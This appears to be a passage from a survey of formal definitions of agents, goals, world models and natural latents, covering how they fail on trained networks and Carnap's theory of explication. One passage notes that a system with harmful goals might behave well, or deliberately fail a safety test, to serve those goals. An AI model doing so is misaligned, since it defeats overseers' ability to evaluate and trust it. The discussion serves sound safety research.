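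Another part of the theory failed in 2025. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that if one latent meets the looser, stochastic conditions, another meets the strict ones with comparable errors. The proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, relied on a claim from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that redrawing a latent using only one of the two parts increases the redundancy error at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later a family of cases in which the growth had no limit.

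After checking the code and the mathematics, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 per cent likely that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. It turned out to be less serious than that. Lorell proved a version of the failed result for a different measure of error, and Gillen and Harwood searched small examples without finding one where the strict conditions gave more than about 1.8 times the error of the looser ones. A new proof of the original claim followed in August 2026. The translation theorem had not relied on the failed step.

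The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Suppose someone swaps the die for another, with an unrelated bias, after the 500th roll. If the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500, they share no information, so the natural latent is a constant. If the parts are the odd-numbered and even-numbered rolls, each contains 250 rolls of each die, and the pair of biases is an approximate natural latent. Both divisions are reasonable, and the definition gives no rule for choosing between them.

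The same problem arose for maximum entropy goal-directedness, which gives a mouse different scores depending on which variables its utility function is allowed to use. It may be less serious for natural latents when the parts are far apart in space or time, because many different divisions then give the same answer, as when almost any two distant chunks of a gas reveal its temperature.

### Finding a latent by resampling

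The examples so far start with a guess, such as the bias of a die, and check it. Wentworth and Lorell also devised a way to construct a natural latent without guessing. For each part, they draw a replacement from its probability distribution given all the other parts. The set of replacements is the latent.

With three batches of 500 rolls, we would resample the first by estimating the die's bias from the other two and simulating 500 new rolls. We would then do the same for the second and third batches, each time using the original rolls of the other two. The new rolls still reflect the bias, but the original order is lost because the other batches contain no information about it. In general, resampling keeps what the parts share and replaces everything else with random noise.

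Wentworth and Lorell proved that if some latent over three or more parts satisfies the stochastic conditions with small errors, the resampled latent does too, with errors at most several times larger. So if the resampled latent has large errors, no latent satisfies the conditions with very small ones. This proof is separate from the one that Gillen and Harwood refuted.

They checked the construction on 24 noisy measurements of one quantity. The quantity itself had no mediation error. Its redundancy error was 2.139 bits, because one measurement gives much less information about it than all 24 do. The resampled latent, which they computed without using the quantity, had errors of 0.001 and 2.131 bits. The construction did about as well as the known answer, though in a system where everything follows a normal distribution and the exact probabilities are available.

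Nobody has the exact probabilities for photographs or text. A network that fills in missing patches of an image could supply approximate ones, but the latent would then depend on what that network had learned. The result would also be another collection of patches, and someone would still have to work out which concept the patches share.

### Attempts to test the hypothesis

Wentworth's 2021 plan had an experiment for each of his three claims. He would simulate physical systems in detail and measure how much information about one region matters far away. He would then check whether that information matched human concepts, and whether networks trained on the simulations learned it. He hoped this would lead to an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could find the natural concepts in any system.

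An early calculation gave some support to the claim about short summaries. In a randomly connected network of variables with linear relationships, two distant regions of 110 variables each were related through only about three to ten dimensions. The calculation couldn't test the claim about human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

Wentworth reported in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that, six months into the project, he had not been able to run the planned experiments. Calculating the relevant information directly would take far too much computation. He had hoped to treat complicated systems as approximately linear within small regions, but this doesn't work for chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow until they swamp almost everything else. Which information survives depends on how the whole system behaves, which a small region doesn't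 show.

Wentworth had turned to theory instead. According to his "Telephone Theorem", information that travels through successive layers of a system's surroundings is, in the long run, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. The surviving information is carried by quantities that are exactly equal in different places, which anticipates the redundancy condition. Wentworth thought he was close to a program that could extract natural abstractions from a simulation, but none appears to have been published since.

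Wentworth later tried a rough experiment on small networks that turn a short list of numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. He calculated how slight changes to the list would alter the image. When two networks trained on the same data produced nearly the same image, the ways it could vary were roughly the same in both. Within one network, patches of the image that were not next to each other depended on the same few directions of change and were otherwise nearly independent.

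Those results fit the hypothesis, but Wentworth described them as heuristic checks and did not derive the predictions carefully from his theory. Also, neighbouring pixels in handwritten digits form strokes that vary in only a few ways, such as slant and thickness, so any network that reproduced the images well would probably give similar results.

In a more ambitious attempt, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months in 2023 and 2024 trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image-generating network, to make edits such as moving one person's head. They deliberately used the quickest methods available, and the editor didn't work very well. They came to regard the project as a major mistake, mainly because it taught them so little. The editor's poor performance is weak evidence against the theory, since the shortcuts could also explain it.

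### What a direct test would involve

When asked how to find natural latents in a model such as Llama, Wentworth said he expected researchers to pick out some internal signal by any convenient method, then check whether it meets the conditions over some choice of variables. He said it was a big open question whether those checks would mainly be statistical tests on samples or an analysis of the model's structure. The 2025 attempt at a proof suggests searching datasets for three variables, each of which accounts for the dependence between the other two.

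No one appears to have published a test of both conditions on a trained network. Redundancy looks easier to check. For example, the network trained on Amazon reviews has a unit that tracks sentiment. Each half of a review usually shows whether the writer liked the product, so researchers could test how well each half alone predicts the unit's value.

Sentiment would almost certainly fail the mediation condition, because the two halves also share a product, a writing style and perhaps a complaint about the delivery. Researchers could add variables until the halves became independent given those variables, but sentiment would then be one component of a large bundle. *The Plan* suggests that researchers can sometimes separate components by finding the parts over which each is natural, as with the individual wires and transistors of a circuit. Measuring what two long passages still share is also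 difficult, and a poor estimate could make mediation appear to hold when it doesn't.

Wentworth prefers to study image generators because images are closer than text to the physical world. Another drawback of text is that a language model learns from people's descriptions of the world, so finding human concepts in it doesn't show that a learner without those descriptions would arrive at them. *The Plan* nevertheless describes the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment as much less well understood than the question of which concepts suit a physical system.

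### Convergence for other reasons

There is more evidence that networks resemble each other than that they use natural latents. As evidence that shared concepts are the normal outcome, Wentworth and Lorell cite the proposal by Huh and colleagues (2024) that different networks are converging on a common representation of the world, the success of merging separately trained models, and the human-readable features that researchers have found in networks.

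But many accounts predict such convergence. Networks may resemble each other because they are trained on the same photographs and text, or because developers use similar designs and training methods. Neither explanation requires the shared variables to meet the mediation and redundancy conditions.

Ziyin and Chuang show that a match between two networks' representations can depend on how the networks were trained. They study simplified networks with only linear steps, trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from a rotation. Most of the best solutions to the training problem don't have this property, so good performance alone can't explain the match. The proof also suggests at least six ways to break the match. Real networks have non-linear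 steps, so the result may not carry over to them.

Convergence also has limits. In the comparison by Sun and Toneva, the GPT-2 and Pythia families seemed to use different methods for the same task, which involved a sentence with two names. Both could still represent the people in the sentence, so this counts against shared algorithms more than shared concepts. To support natural latents specifically, researchers would need to find environments where the theory and similarity of training predict different sets of variables, then see which set the networks learn.

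### Concepts that depend on the learner

People don't always share concepts. In a discussion of the original proposal, one commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by picturing a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists found this method very hard to understand, and the navigators found maps drawn from above just as hard, although both systems guide a boat to the right place.

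Wentworth accepts that learners need not all use the same concepts; people on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural concepts are separate, with no continuous range of slightly different ones in between, so two people who both have a concept of snow have the same one. This would still help researchers, because they could identify a network's concept without specifying it in endless detail. However, it is a weaker claim than saying that every learner will have the concepts we need, and the navigators show that two good systems for the same task can be hard to translate between.

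A commenter on *The Plan* thinks the problem is worse for concepts that depend on the learner's kind of mind, such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness. An AI might find them no more natural than the Polynesian navigators found maps. Temperature can be a natural latent because of how gases behave, whatever the observer is like, whereas what people find funny depends partly on human minds. An AI that predicts human behaviour might still learn the concept of humour, since jokes affect what people say and do, but it could learn to predict laughter without using that concept in its own goals.

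## How the definitions fail on trained networks

Researchers have tested six of the ten definitions at least once on an ordinary trained network. The other four, which are the causal definition of an agent, maximum entropy goal-directedness, the world-model theorem and natural latents, have had only partial tests or none.

| Definition | What the tester supplies | Largest system tried | Main problem |
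|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adapts to the effects of its actions | Variables, and which of them are mechanisms | Worked examples only | Labels change with the variables, and few frozen networks count |
| A goal predicts behaviour better than chance does | Outcome variables and a class of utility functions | A 4-by-10 grid, with no trained network | Any deterministic policy passes if utility can depend on actions |
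| A goal-directed system fully uses its abilities | Tasks, subtasks and a simulation of full effort | Commercial models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The estimate of ability can be too low |
| Goals are consistent preferences | Outcomes and forced choices between them | Commercial models such as GPT-4o | Consistent choices did not predict effort in other tasks |
| Goal-directed policies suit sparse rewards | Two ways of generating example policies | Llama-2-7B | Classifiers apparently learned side effects of training |
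| Choices reveal a world model | Goals, and evidence that the agent is competent | Planning agents in a 625-state maze and an Atari-based environment | Real agents fail completely at some goals |
| A network accepts exactly the legal continuations | The true rules and a probability threshold | GPT-4, on seating puzzles | A network can fail although its activations contain a good map |
| A simple function reads the world's state from the activations | A description of the state and a class of probes | GPT-OSS-20B, on a grid | Success depends on how the tester describes the state |
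| A network implements an algorithm | The algorithm and a class of maps | Llama-3.1-8B | With powerful maps, random networks pass too |
| A shared concept is a natural latent | A division of the world into parts | Rough checks on small image generators | Different divisions give different latents |

How far researchers have tested each definition has depended largely on the access it requires. Some definitions require only a model's answers to prompts, so researchers could try them on commercial models. Tests that read or edit activations need open weights, and researchers have run them on models of modest size. Maximum entropy goal-directedness also requires access to the system's environment.

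### When something always fits

Several definitions require only that *some* utility function, probe or map fits the network, so testers who can choose from a wide enough range will always find one that fits. For utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues describe two remedies, excluding the system's own actions or penalising complicated functions.

Both remedies leave a choice that the definition doesn't settle. A strict limit can exclude the right answer, as it did when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. A penalty requires deciding how much fit to give up for simplicity, and nobody has a principled way to decide that.

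### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a mouse hears "left" or "right" with equal probability and always obeys. If the utility function depends only on the mouse's final position, the mouse scores zero, because it ends up on each side half the time. If the utility function may also depend on the instruction, the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same is true of any system that receives its goal as an input, as language models do.

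The description affects even a basic measure such as how predictable a model is. Arghal and colleagues estimated the entropy of GPT-OSS-20B's policy from how often it made each move over repeated runs. After the model has reasoned, it gives the move it is about to make a probability close to 1. Entropy calculated from that probability would make the model look almost perfectly predictable, even if it often chose differently from one run to the next.

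In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues advise researchers to choose variables that they know exactly how to measure and set. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. These rules exclude badly formed models but still allow many different ones. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that the level of detail might affect whether the algorithms find any agent.

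### False assumptions and arbitrary thresholds

Theorems about goals and world models usually make assumptions that trained networks don't satisfy. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that there are strict limits on what observers can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour. These limits arise because the agent's internal model can differ from the real environment and because the conditions the agent faces can change.

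One response is to choose an environment where the assumptions hold. Arghal and colleagues showed their model the whole grid, partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did badly and often retraced their steps when they could see only part of it. Full visibility let them calculate the best moves and made it easier to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. But agents working on real tasks rarely see everything relevant, so the results may not apply to them.

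Researchers also have to loosen exact conditions, because almost no trained network meets them. For example, the taxi network's compression score depended heavily on the probability threshold, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives no basis for choosing one.

With a graded measure, someone who wants to know whether a policy is goal-directed enough to worry about still has to choose a cut-off.

### Goals have no answer key

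Researchers who tested for world models usually knew the right answer, such as the street map or the colour of every disc on the Othello board, so they could count errors and sometimes work out what caused them. Researchers who test for goals don't have a known answer to check against. Even if they know what a network's training rewarded, the network may have learned to pursue something else.

Researchers can compare one measure with another. Everitt and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by counting how many times a model measured a block. The task resembles a psychological test in which people do larger and larger tasks for the same reward until they stop. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can get stuck in a loop when it has to repeat a command. A high count may therefore come from looping rather than persistence.

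Behaviour can also mislead when a system has a reason to hide its goals. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if doing so served those goals. Two behavioural measures could then both be wrong even though they agree.

### Random networks and random features

Even without knowing the right answer, researchers can check whether a test gives a positive result where it shouldn't. Heap and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

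- the trained model
- the same model before any training
- a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- a similar version that kept the trained vectors for each word
- the trained model with random noise as its input, different each time even for the same word

For each autoencoder, another language model wrote short descriptions of 100 features, then used them to judge whether marked words in a text activated each feature. The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to the scores for the noise input. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations showed broadly the same pattern.

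The random networks' single-word features were easy to describe. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a version with random weights, another was active on the letters "lat" in both "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions, a difference that an average score doesn't show.

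Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. An autoencoder normally learns a direction in activation space for each feature. They fixed these directions at random in some versions and kept them close to their random starting points in others. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on the accuracy of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

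This comparison makes the standard scores look worse than they are. The closest matches came mostly from autoencoders whose directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature, but it can reach a similarity of 0.6 to that feature while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. These autoencoders could therefore learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed, the share of variation that one type of autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for another type fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

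Even completely fixed directions identified concepts from single features as well as learned ones did, with a score of 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### Planting the right answer

Another kind of control checks whether a test finds a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder tested explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

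Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a larger test of this kind on a similar problem in human vision. In the original experiment, people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear map from the representations of each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of these judgements. With the most flexible maps, several networks predicted people's choices almost as well as the variation between people allows, and no network was significantly better than all the others.

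They then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgements with as much randomness as human ones. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to each set of judgements and checked which one best predicted new judgements about new photographs. If good prediction identifies the right network, the best predictor should be the network that generated the data.

The right network ranked first less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand judgements, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would pick it 5 per cent of the time. The mistakes were systematic, and one version of OpenAI's CLIP often ranked first on data generated by other networks. Giving every map the same number of adjustable parameters didn't help. Less flexible maps identified the right network more reliably but predicted human judgements less well.

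The same thing could happen when researchers search for the utility function that best predicts a policy, or for the map that best aligns a network with an algorithm. CliffWorld accidentally tested the utility-function search, which found a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for. A proper test would be to generate behaviour from many known utility functions and count how often the search recovers them.

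Passing such a test would still not be enough, because the test always includes the right answer among the candidates, while researchers studying a trained network may not have thought of the right goal or algorithm. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing test cases on which the candidates disagree. For the same reason, researchers learn more by moving the cheese than by watching the mouse find it in the usual place.

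### Repairs, narrower claims and doubts

Some failures led to better definitions. Some measures of goal-directedness did not separate effort from ability, so Everitt and colleagues compared a model's performance with what it could achieve at full effort. Probes could succeed trivially, so a world model is now required to be harder to read from the input than from the network.

Other failures led to narrower claims. Richens and colleagues showed that general agents contain a recoverable world model, but did not show that the agents use it. The recommender example in *Discovering Agents* similarly narrowed claims about incentives. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust the existing analysis of game graphs when only the agents' policies adapt to changes elsewhere in the system, but not otherwise. A recommender that learns from a model of its users may not meet that condition.

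Definitions of agency may fail because people use the word for several different things. *Discovering Agents* lists seven earlier characterisations. One describes optimising systems, which are regions of the world that can be relied on to end up in one of a few configurations. In another, agents are ways for the future to influence the past.

Two definitions of agency classify AlphaGo's policy network differently. Under Orseau and colleagues' definition, the network is a good candidate for an agent because it has a short description, "it wants to win". Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the frozen network generally isn't an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules of Go changed. Both definitions are compatible with the same facts about what the network does and how it came to do it, so further experiments on the network would not settle which definition is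 right.

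## Whether empirical fit makes a definition good

In a 1950 book on probability, Carnap described how scientists and philosophers replace vague concepts with exact ones. He thought one exact concept could serve a purpose better than another, but that none was the correct version of the vague concept, so he would not have asked which definition of an agent is right. He proposed four criteria for judging the replacements. Agreement with observed cases is not one of them, so it is not obvious how tests on trained networks help judge a definition.

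### Fish and temperature

Carnap called the vague concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. The first step is to make clear which use of a word one has in mind. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates, someone who wants to explicate "true" should first set aside the carpenter's use of the word and phrases such as "a true democracy". The replacement should then meet four criteria, each to a sufficient degree:

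- Similarity: it can take the place of the old concept in most cases where people have used that concept.
- Exactness: it has explicit rules of use that connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many general statements.
- Simplicity: its definition, and the laws that contain it, are as simple as the other criteria allow.

In Carnap's best-known example, "fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which he called piscis, for cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. The new concept was less similar to the old one but more fruitful. Animals in the narrower group share many other properties, so zoologists could generalize more about them than about water-dwelling animals as a whole, which have little else in common. Justus (2011) notes in *Carnap on concept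 determination* that the example is dated, because biologists now exclude whales mainly because of their ancestry. Carnap's account allows for this, since scientists can later replace an explicatum too.

His other example is temperature. "Hot" and "cold" only sort things into classes and "warmer" puts them in order, while temperature gives each a number. The number allows finer distinctions and appears in laws such as the one relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It can also conflict with the old concept. An object can feel colder because someone's body has changed, even though the object's temperature has stayed the same, and people have learned to trust the thermometer in such cases.

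An exact formula does not by itself make a definition good. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that "piscis" would be a better concept for zoology than "fish" even if it were just as vague. On exactness, he therefore requires only that a replacement be no vaguer than the original.

### Theorems without laws, and laws without theorems

Carnap held that a concept is fruitful if it supports general statements, which are theorems for logical concepts and empirical laws for others. "Agent", "goal" and "world model" describe physical systems, so definitions of them should support empirical laws. Some have so far led mainly to theorems. Natural latents, for example, have a translation theorem but no full test on a trained network. Other definitions have led to empirical regularities without theorems. Everitt and colleagues, for example, found a fairly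 stable ranking of models that their definition doesn't imply.

Justus describes the same split in ecologists' definitions of stability. Under one definition, which comes from the mathematics of changing systems, a community of species at equilibrium is stable if, for any band around the equilibrium, however narrow, a small enough disturbance will never push the community outside it. A large body of theory comes with this definition, but checking whether a real meadow meets it requires either an accurate mathematical model, which is seldom available, or observations that go on indefinitely.

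The other definition is a quantity that ecologists can calculate from field data:

stability = average total biomass / √(sum of variances + sum of covariances)

The variances measure how much each species fluctuates, and the covariances, with each pair counted twice, measure how far the species fluctuate together. Suppose two grasses each average 100 grams per square metre with a variance of 200. If they vary independently, the stability is 200/√400 = 10. If one tends to do well when the other does badly, with a covariance of −150, the stability is 200/√100 = 20. A few years of harvests are enough for an estimate, but the formula doesn't have the same mathematical theory behind it.

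Like the first definition of stability, a definition of a goal or a world model may yield only theorems. We then learn what would follow if a network met the conditions, and perhaps what to look for, but nothing about any particular network until someone checks it. A definition that yields only empirical regularities is useful sooner, but we may not know why they hold, and so whether they will hold for the next generation of models.

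Carnap's account of fruitfulness also has gaps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he didn't explain how to count general statements, although anyone can turn one law into endless trivial variants. Biology and the human sciences also have few exceptionless laws of the kind found in physics. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested asking instead whether a concept helps to answer significant questions. His test suits trained networks better, because researchers would value a reliable way to tell whether a network will still go for the coin after someone moves it, even if no law covered all networks.

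Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, propose that a fruitful concept leads to discoveries that would have been harder or impossible with the concept it replaces. They compare explication with simple statistical formulas that outperform experts. One formula uses a personality questionnaire to predict whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70 per cent of cases, while experts are right in 55 to 67 per cent. Part of the advantage is that a formula always gives the same output for the same input, whereas expert radiologists who see the same X-ray on another day contradict their earlier verdict 20 per cent of the time.

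A measure of goal-directedness has this consistency too. But psychologists could show that their formula was better only because they had diagnoses to compare it with, and researchers testing for goals have no such known answers. The closest substitute is to use the measure to predict something observable, such as what a network does in a changed environment.

### Changing the subject

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication in 1963. He argued that people puzzled by an ordinary concept want to understand that concept, and that giving them rules for a different, scientific one "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

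Carnap replied that many of these problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, he accepted that restating a problem precisely may make it disappear, and took this as a sign that the original wording had caused it. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority, since people could have grown up with quite different languages, and exact languages developed out of everyday ones so gradually that any dividing line would be arbitrary.

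Strawson also argued that to show a replacement is worth having, one must relate it to the concept it replaces. This seems to require an exact grasp of the old concept, and anyone who had that would not need the replacement. But Carnap's method requires only a few agreed examples of what the old concept does and doesn't cover to begin.

Brun accepts that an explication can change the subject, but thinks whether it does depends on the purpose. For a botanist, aubergines and bananas are berries, but strawberries are not. This classification is useful in botany, but it wouldn't give a cook who asked for berries what they wanted.

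The same test helps with definitions of goals. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the same score to a mouse that always reaches the cheese and a mouse that always runs from it. Someone who wants to know what "wanting cheese" means could object to this, but someone worried about AI systems that reliably bring about unintended outcomes has less reason to, because a system that reliably does the opposite of what its developers wanted is also a concern. The definition in *Discovering Agents* is more open to Strawson's objection. It generally counts the training process as the agent instead of the frozen network, so it is about a different subject if the worry is what a network will do after its release.

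Dutilh Novaes and Reck find a deeper difficulty in Carnap's criteria. A replacement has to match the old concept to count as a replacement for it, but it also has to differ from the old concept to reveal anything new. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization, and conclude that some mismatch is the goal of a fruitful explication. They mention a milder reading, in which the criteria trade off against each other, but reject it because similarity remains indispensable. The milder reading still seems adequate for Carnap's own example, because the concepts fish and piscis match on cod and differ on whales, and it is not contradictory to want both.

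On either reading, a clash between a definition and common opinion about some network doesn't by itself count against the definition. It depends on whether the definition helps researchers generalise or predict. Excluding whales from the category of fish allowed zoologists to generalise about the animals that remained in it. But when a powerful enough map makes a network with random weights count as implementing an algorithm, that classification doesn't help anyone predict anything new about the network.

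### A recipe for explication

Carnap gave little practical guidance, so Brun turned his remarks into a recipe with four steps. He illustrates it with the scale of mineral hardness named after Friedrich Mohs:

1. Identify the task. "Harder" here means more resistant to scratching, as opposed to bending or breaking. The purpose is to help mineralogists identify minerals by a robust and easy test.
2. Set conditions of adequacy. Diamond must come out harder than most other minerals, and talc must not come out hard at all. If one mineral is harder than a second and the second is harder than a third, the first must be harder than the third. Covering all minerals matters more than precision.
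3. Introduce the new concept. One mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark.
4. Assess the result. The scratch test does very well, with the minor flaw that some minerals resist scratching better on one face than on another.

Brun adds that the last step takes judgement, because there is no exact rule for weighing one condition against another, and that people often have to revise earlier steps.

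The example shows one way empirical fit can affect whether a definition is good. The definition doesn't guarantee that scratching puts minerals in a consistent order. If the minerals had formed cycles, the definition would have failed one of its conditions. The test of consistent preferences in language models works the same way, because the models' choices could also have formed cycles.

Writing down the conditions first also makes a failure easier to interpret. If Xu and Rivera had agreed beforehand that a looping taxi must score low, their result would have been clear evidence against the classifiers.

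### Starting from intuitions or from risks

In 2021 a group of AI safety researchers reviewed what people in the field meant by "goal-directed" and drew up a set of conditions much like those in Brun's second step. They found five:

- Only some utility functions may count as goals, because every behaviour maximises at least one.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the better a description in terms of goals should predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical description.
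- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- They should also pursue goals over longer periods.
- They should pursue their goals more efficiently, but need only a minimal ability to achieve them.

The reviewers drew these tests from the literature and did not endorse all of them. The condition about longer periods, for instance, comes almost entirely from work on AI risk. Psychologists and Dennett will call a system goal-directed even if it considers only the near future.

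No definition tested on networks so far meets all five. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices comes closest to meeting the second, and the ratio used by Everitt and colleagues addresses the fifth.

One of the proposals that the reviewers found most promising cannot be tested exactly on any network. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, defines a policy as having goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well takes at least g bits more to describe than the goal does. The goal includes initial beliefs about the world. Of two policies with the same goal, the one with the higher g does better, which fits the condition about efficiency. But a policy's description length is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general method can calculate that length.

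The reviewers planned to make the intuitive concept exact and then check whether arguments about AI risk hold for the exact version. A critic proposed starting from the arguments instead and looking for a concept that would make them work. If there is no such concept, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news. The critic worried that checking definitions against intuitions might exclude one that worked for arguments about risk.

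An argument in Grace (2021) illustrates the backward approach. Not every behaviour endangers humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that is consistent with any behaviour cannot imply that AI is dangerous. The two approaches agree here, because the reviewers' first condition also excludes such concepts.

One of the reviewers had tried the backward approach and given it up. For example, Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal will try to improve themselves. His argument uses only the property that a goal-directed system does what helps it reach its goal, which is the intuitive concept again. It would also be extremely hard to prove that *no* concept makes such arguments work.

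Another critic doubted that the two approaches were distinct, because intuitions about extreme cases such as superintelligent machines already take the risks into account, while intuitions about humans alone would leave out important ideas. This critic also thought that agency, like tables or democracy, may have no formal definition. The critic wanted researchers to treat it as a loose cluster of traits, such as making long-term plans, and work out which traits make a system dangerous and which kinds of training produce them. The reviewer then dropped the distinction between the forward and backward approaches, but still expected to find a core concept that researchers could adapt to AI safety.

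If the cluster view is right, exact definitions of the separate traits are still useful. For example, Bush and colleagues defined planning and tested part of their definition by intervening on the Sokoban network, though these tests didn't settle whether the network is an agent.

Carnap's work on confirmation shows why it can help to split a concept. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis probable, but also when it only makes the hypothesis more probable than before. If "probable" means above 50 per cent, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 10 to 30 per cent confirms it only in the second sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this absurd result disappears when the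 two senses are separated, because some of the assumptions hold for one sense and some for the other.

An argument about AI risk could go wrong if one premise used "agent" for a system that adapts to the effects of its actions, and another used it for a system whose behavior has a short description in terms of a goal. Keeping both definitions but giving them different names would avoid this. Brun (2026) sets out conditions under which different explications of a concept amount to pluralism about it.

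### Must a definition fit today's networks?

Those who use empirical fit to judge whether a definition is adequate treat clear cases as data. Kosoy has suggested that intuitions serve philosophy as experimental results serve science. On this view, a definition should give the expected answer for obvious examples, and a definition of learned structure should exclude networks that have learned nothing. This is a good way to catch definitions that are too permissive. Applied strictly, however, it would also have ruled out classifying whales as mammals, because people once thought whales were clearly fish.

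On Carnap's view, fit matters only because it affects fruitfulness. A concept that applies to nothing real supports no interesting empirical laws, and one that applies to everything supports only trivial ones. A definition can misclassify some familiar cases if it is fruitful enough in others. For the taxi network, the useful comparison is then between what different definitions let researchers predict. The definition based on outputs showed that the shortest-route network was the worse of the two, and decoding the taxi's position explained why the better network made illegal turns.

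A definition might also be good even if no present network satisfies it. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law is useful because it approximately describes the many gases that are close to ideal. Exact causal abstraction and perfect natural latents might be useful in the same way, but only if a near match has nearly the same consequences as a perfect one. Researchers have to establish this separately for each kind of error. Natural latents, for instance, are more robust to small errors in their conditions than to small disagreements between agents' predictions.

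The remaining worry is that a definition that fits today's networks may mislead us about later ones. Defining "planet" raised a similar problem. Astronomers agreed on nine planets without an official definition until they found other bodies much like Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union considered a definition that required a planet to orbit the sun and be massive enough for gravity to make it round. The definition it adopted also requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excludes Pluto. Both definitions fit the other eight planets equally well, so studying those eight more closely could not have shown which definition to choose.

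Definitions of agency could agree about today's networks and disagree about their successors. Most of the networks in these tests had fixed weights, so the tests provide little evidence about how a definition would apply to a system that keeps learning during use. Still, researchers can examine only existing systems, and definitions have failed on them in ways their inventors did not expect.

Carnap's position seems the most reasonable of the four, provided that "fruitful" includes being useful for the systems people are worried about. Fit to current networks is then evidence about a definition's value, but the evidence is weaker the more later systems differ from current ones.

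### Two definitions against the four criteria

Maximum entropy goal-directedness and causal abstraction do well on different criteria:

| Criterion | Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Good for clear cases, poor for reflexes | Good with simple maps, poor with unrestricted ones |
| Exactness | High, given the variables, utility functions and situations | High, given a class of maps |
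| Fruitfulness | Some theorems, no laws about trained networks | Successful predictions about particular networks |
| Simplicity | A short formula, but a hard search if the goal is unknown | A simple idea, but the maps can be complicated |

The worst mismatch between maximum entropy goal-directedness and the ordinary concept is that the measure can count a reflex, such as always turning left, as goal-directed. This matters for safety because a reflex and a goal lead to different behaviour when the environment changes.

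The formula is exact only after someone has chosen its variables. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Carnap's approach suggests a milder conclusion, since making a choice for a stated purpose is a normal part of explication. But researchers have not agreed on a purpose that would settle which variables to choose.

On fruitfulness, the definition has theorems but no laws, since MacDermott and colleagues' experiments describe the measure more than any trained system.

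With causal abstraction, similarity depends on which maps are permitted. The definition comes close to what researchers mean when they say that a network uses an algorithm if only rotations are permitted, but Sutter and colleagues proved that it includes far too much if any map is. Their theorem is an awkward case for Carnap's idea of fruitfulness, because it is the kind of general statement he wanted, yet it makes the unrestricted concept less useful.

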